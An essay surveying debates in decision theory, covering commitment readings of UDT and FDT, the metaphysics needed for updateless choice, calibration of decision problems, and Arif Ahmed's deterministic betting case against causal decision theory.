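*Decision theory and metaphysics*, a 2026 sequence of posts, begins by recasting the recommendations of UDT and FDT as "commitment theory". Nearly everyone agrees that before meeting a blackmailer who predicts people, a person should commit to not paying if she can, and that before getting lost in the desert, she should commit to paying the driver who rescues her. She can cover all such cases at once by committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. When she later pays the driver, she need not claim that paying is rational at that moment, only that she is following a plan that saved her life.

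This makes even extreme recommendations easier to understand. In a variant of a case by MacAskill, a long-dead predictor has left two boxes. Taking the right-hand box means a few hours of cleaning up. Taking the left-hand box is harmless unless it holds a bomb, which the predictor put there only if it expected the agent to take the right-hand box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT still recommends taking the left-hand box when the agent looks inside and sees a bomb.

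Let C be the badness of having to clean up and D the badness of burning to death. Committing to the right-hand box has a badness of C, and committing to the left-hand box has an expected badness of D × 10⁻²⁴. In advance, committing to the left-hand box is better unless D is more than a trillion trillion times C. Someone who made that commitment and then finds a bomb in the box can say that she has been fantastically unlucky, without having to say that picking up a live bomb is a good idea, considered by itself.

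But a commitment can only guide someone who had the chance to make it. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, from the same sequence, describes an AI that receives a blackmail threat as soon as it comes into existence, so it had no chance to bind itself beforehand. A causal agent also has reason to adopt only commitments that will affect future predictions, so it would not bind itself to refuse a blackmailer who had already made his prediction. The commitment account therefore matches UDT on most of what a person should do in practice, but gives no reason for the choices that only UDT and its relatives recommend.

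### What would have to be true

The sequence concludes that those remaining choices need metaphysics, meaning claims about what exists and what the agent is. It describes three ways to justify refusing the blackmailer without an earlier commitment:

- Other branches of reality exist, and refusing keeps the agent from being a victim in some of them.
- There is one reality, and refusing makes it the case that the threat never happened.
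- The agent is an abstract computation, and what it returns determines whether the threat occurs in the physical world.

Soares argues for something like the second by dividing the hitchhiker's situation at the cash machine into two cases. If the driver reasoned badly about her, she should keep the $1,000. If the driver reasoned correctly, "I am in the city and I refuse" is a contradiction, so the problem has to specify what happens to someone who would refuse. As the problem is stated, such people die in the desert, which makes refusing worse than paying in this case. The hitchhiker might answer that refusing would show that the driver had made a mistake. Soares replies that she doesn't control the driver's accuracy.

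The two sides disagree about what would happen if the agent refused to pay. A causal theorist holds that the agent would still be in the city and the driver's prediction would be wrong, while Soares holds that the driver would have predicted the refusal, so the agent would never have reached the city. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes Soares denying that his view gives up guaranteed money, but accepting that calling it "flat-out metaphysically wrong" would be a valid counterargument.

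One commenter on the post thinks no metaphysics is necessary, because someone with ordinary beliefs about the world can judge acts by whether they belong to the most successful strategy. The post's author asked how refusing could be the most successful strategy for the newly created AI, which ends up worse off. The commenter answered that refusing has the best results in a model where one varies the AI's strategy and predicts what follows. This position is consistent, but it assumes the standard that causal theorists reject. It does not explain why that model should guide an agent who has already received the threat.

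An agent could care about what happens in other possible worlds even if those worlds are not real. The post dismisses this as a formal trick, on the grounds that nobody cares about what they don't, at gut level, believe to be real. Dai replied that UDT, his original theory, had stated its metaphysics from the start and allowed its decision maker to care about mathematical structures whether or not they existed physically. He agreed that the presentation of FDT had played this down.

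Dai also raised a difficulty that none of the three options removes. If all possible worlds exist, it makes sense for an agent not to discard the ones its observations rule out. But an agent that ignores what it has learned about mathematics has to give weight to worlds where a digit of pi is different, and it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist. The first versions of UDT updated on logical facts, and Dai was not satisfied with his later attempt to change this.

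The post's author suggested treating mathematical knowledge as one more experience that could mislead. An agent who believes that the twentieth digit of pi is even might be a computation that has made a mistake, in a world where the digit is odd. Another commenter objected that this changes the question from what would follow if the digit were different to what happens to an agent whose reasoning has failed. The author acknowledged that the suggestion also works less well for facts simple enough to grasp all at once. He prefers to "deflate" the notions of existence and instantiation, which he admits is itself a metaphysical move. In its last step, *Decision theory and metaphysics* argues that the metaphysics the theory needs is true.

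### Coherence among an agent's decisions

One can also defend updateless choice without saying that the agent influences anything unusual. Many decisions count as the decisions of one agent because they mostly serve the same purposes. Good advice should not set them against each other. In counterfactual mugging, refusing saves one possible self $100 and costs the other $10,000, which is a bad exchange if both are working towards the same end.

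To make this precise, its defenders define a decision problem as something that takes a decision procedure and returns an outcome. The problem may run the procedure several times, including inside a predictor's hypothetical, but may not read its code. A problem is *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies match what happens when that procedure is put into it. The smoking lesion is not calibrated for CDT, because CDT's followers all smoke, and so smoking is not a sign of the lesion among them. It would be unfair to fault a theory for its answer to a problem its followers could never face. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes passes the test, because one can put any procedure into it and see what happens.

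Updateless policies do best on average over calibrated problems. But a stricter definition of calibration would require the agent's beliefs to be accurate each time something consults it, including when a predictor is only imagining it. The person asked for $100 would then have to accept that she might be part of Omega's prediction. If she thinks this is as likely as not, and cares about the real person's winnings, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same figure that UDT gives, so an agent that updates can also pay. The case for ignoring observations therefore depends partly on whether a problem can be fair if it involves consulting an agent who wrongly believes she is real.

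One reader of this argument thought the smoking lesion was the better-defined problem, because an imperfect correlation leaves people free to resist the urge to smoke. The same reader thought that taking both boxes should not even count as an option when the predictor is infallible and the million dollars is in plain view. Another reader objected to a version in which the agent sees an empty box and still leaves the $1,000 behind. Leaving it makes sense only if the predictor considers what she would do on seeing an empty box. If the predictor considers only what she would do on seeing the million, she loses nothing by taking the $1,000.

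The updateless verdict has a drawback too, since the agent needs a source for its starting probabilities. EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT needs those and causal information. Lewis wanted decision theory to be able to advise people who are somewhat irrational about themselves, which a calibration requirement would rule out.

The argument then depends on how far an agent's decisions must serve a common purpose. A modest requirement is that she reject a policy if another would be better for one of her possible selves and worse for none. This is enough for the two copies who earn $10 by choosing different options, since both gain by coordinating. It does not settle counterfactual mugging, because paying is worse for the person who saw heads and better for the one who saw tails. The case for paying must also assume that each cares about the other's winnings. The coherence argument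 allows an agent not to care, by treating how the coin landed as part of what she values, so she can refuse without inconsistency. Relying on coherence avoids the metaphysical question, but coherence alone does not require everyone to be updateless.

### What causal theories let a choice change

If the laws of nature are deterministic, causal theorists face a similar problem. They evaluate an act by what it would bring about, but the past and the laws together allow only one act, so it is not obvious what it means to suppose another.

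The philosopher Arif Ahmed exploits this in a case quoted in *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a guide to cooperation between agents whose choices are correlated across a large universe. Bob has a proposition P written on a slip of paper, and the agent must take one of two bets on it. Bet 1 risks $1 to win $10, and Bet 2 risks $10 to win $1. Bob then reveals that P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2 now.

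| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | +$10 | −$1 |
| **Bet 2** | +$1 | −$10 |

The causal argument goes as follows:

1. P is about the past state of the world and what that state causes.
2. Nothing the agent does now affects the past or the laws, so P is causally independent of the choice.
3. Let *p* be the probability of P. Bet 1 is then worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1, and Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10.
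4. Bet 1 is better by $9 for every value of *p*, so CDT recommends it.

But in a deterministic world, an agent who takes Bet 1 had a past that caused her to do so, so P is false and she loses $1. An agent who takes Bet 2 makes P true and wins $1. As with the exact copy, CDT's comparison uses two cells that can never occur, though this case involves no copy or predictor.

Ahmed holds that any theory worth calling causal must recommend Bet 1. A reader quoted alongside the case doesn't see why. The proposition on the slip of paper amounts to "you will take Bet 2", and the agent can make that true by taking that bet. A causal theorist can accept this answer only by rejecting step 2, which requires a different account of what to hold fixed. Someone certain to take Bet 2 has three ways to suppose that she takes Bet 1. She can keep both the past and the laws, which gives a contradiction; keep the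 past and imagine a small violation of the laws just before she acts; or keep the laws and imagine a different past.

Allowing a small violation preserves the causal argument, since P remains true in the supposed situation and Bet 1 appears to pay $10. It causes other trouble. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* imagines a demon that searches for violations of physics and destroys the universe if it finds one. The demon should make no difference, because physics is never violated. Yet consider a causal agent choosing between $5 and $10, who thinks it 60% likely that the laws and the past will lead her to take the $5. Count the destruction of the universe as a loss of $1,000,000. Whenever she supposes an act that she was not going to perform, she has to include the demon:

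$5: 0.6 × $5 − 0.4 × $1,000,000 = −$399,997

$10: 0.4 × $10 − 0.6 × $1,000,000 = −$599,996

She takes the $5 because she expected to. The theory avoids the spurious proof that misled the proof-searching agent, but a demon that never acts still leads her to the same bad choice.

Schwarz is right that most versions of CDT do not require anyone to suppose a logical impossibility. When a causal theorist imagines taking one box, she imagines a world in which her decision procedure outputs taking one box, and such worlds are possible. FDT's suppositions are stranger. However, Ahmed's case shows that avoiding contradiction is not enough, because the agent still has to know which possible worlds to consider.

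Ahmed's reader gets the answer she wanted, Bet 2, if we suppose that her past would have been different had she chosen differently. A past that led her to Bet 1 would make her lose, and one that led her to Bet 2 would make her win. But then the past depends on her choice, although her choice does not cause it. In Newcomb's problem, the past that would have been different includes the disposition that the predictor examined. A causal theorist who takes Bet 2 for this reason has to explain why the prediction should stay fixed when the rest of her history does not.
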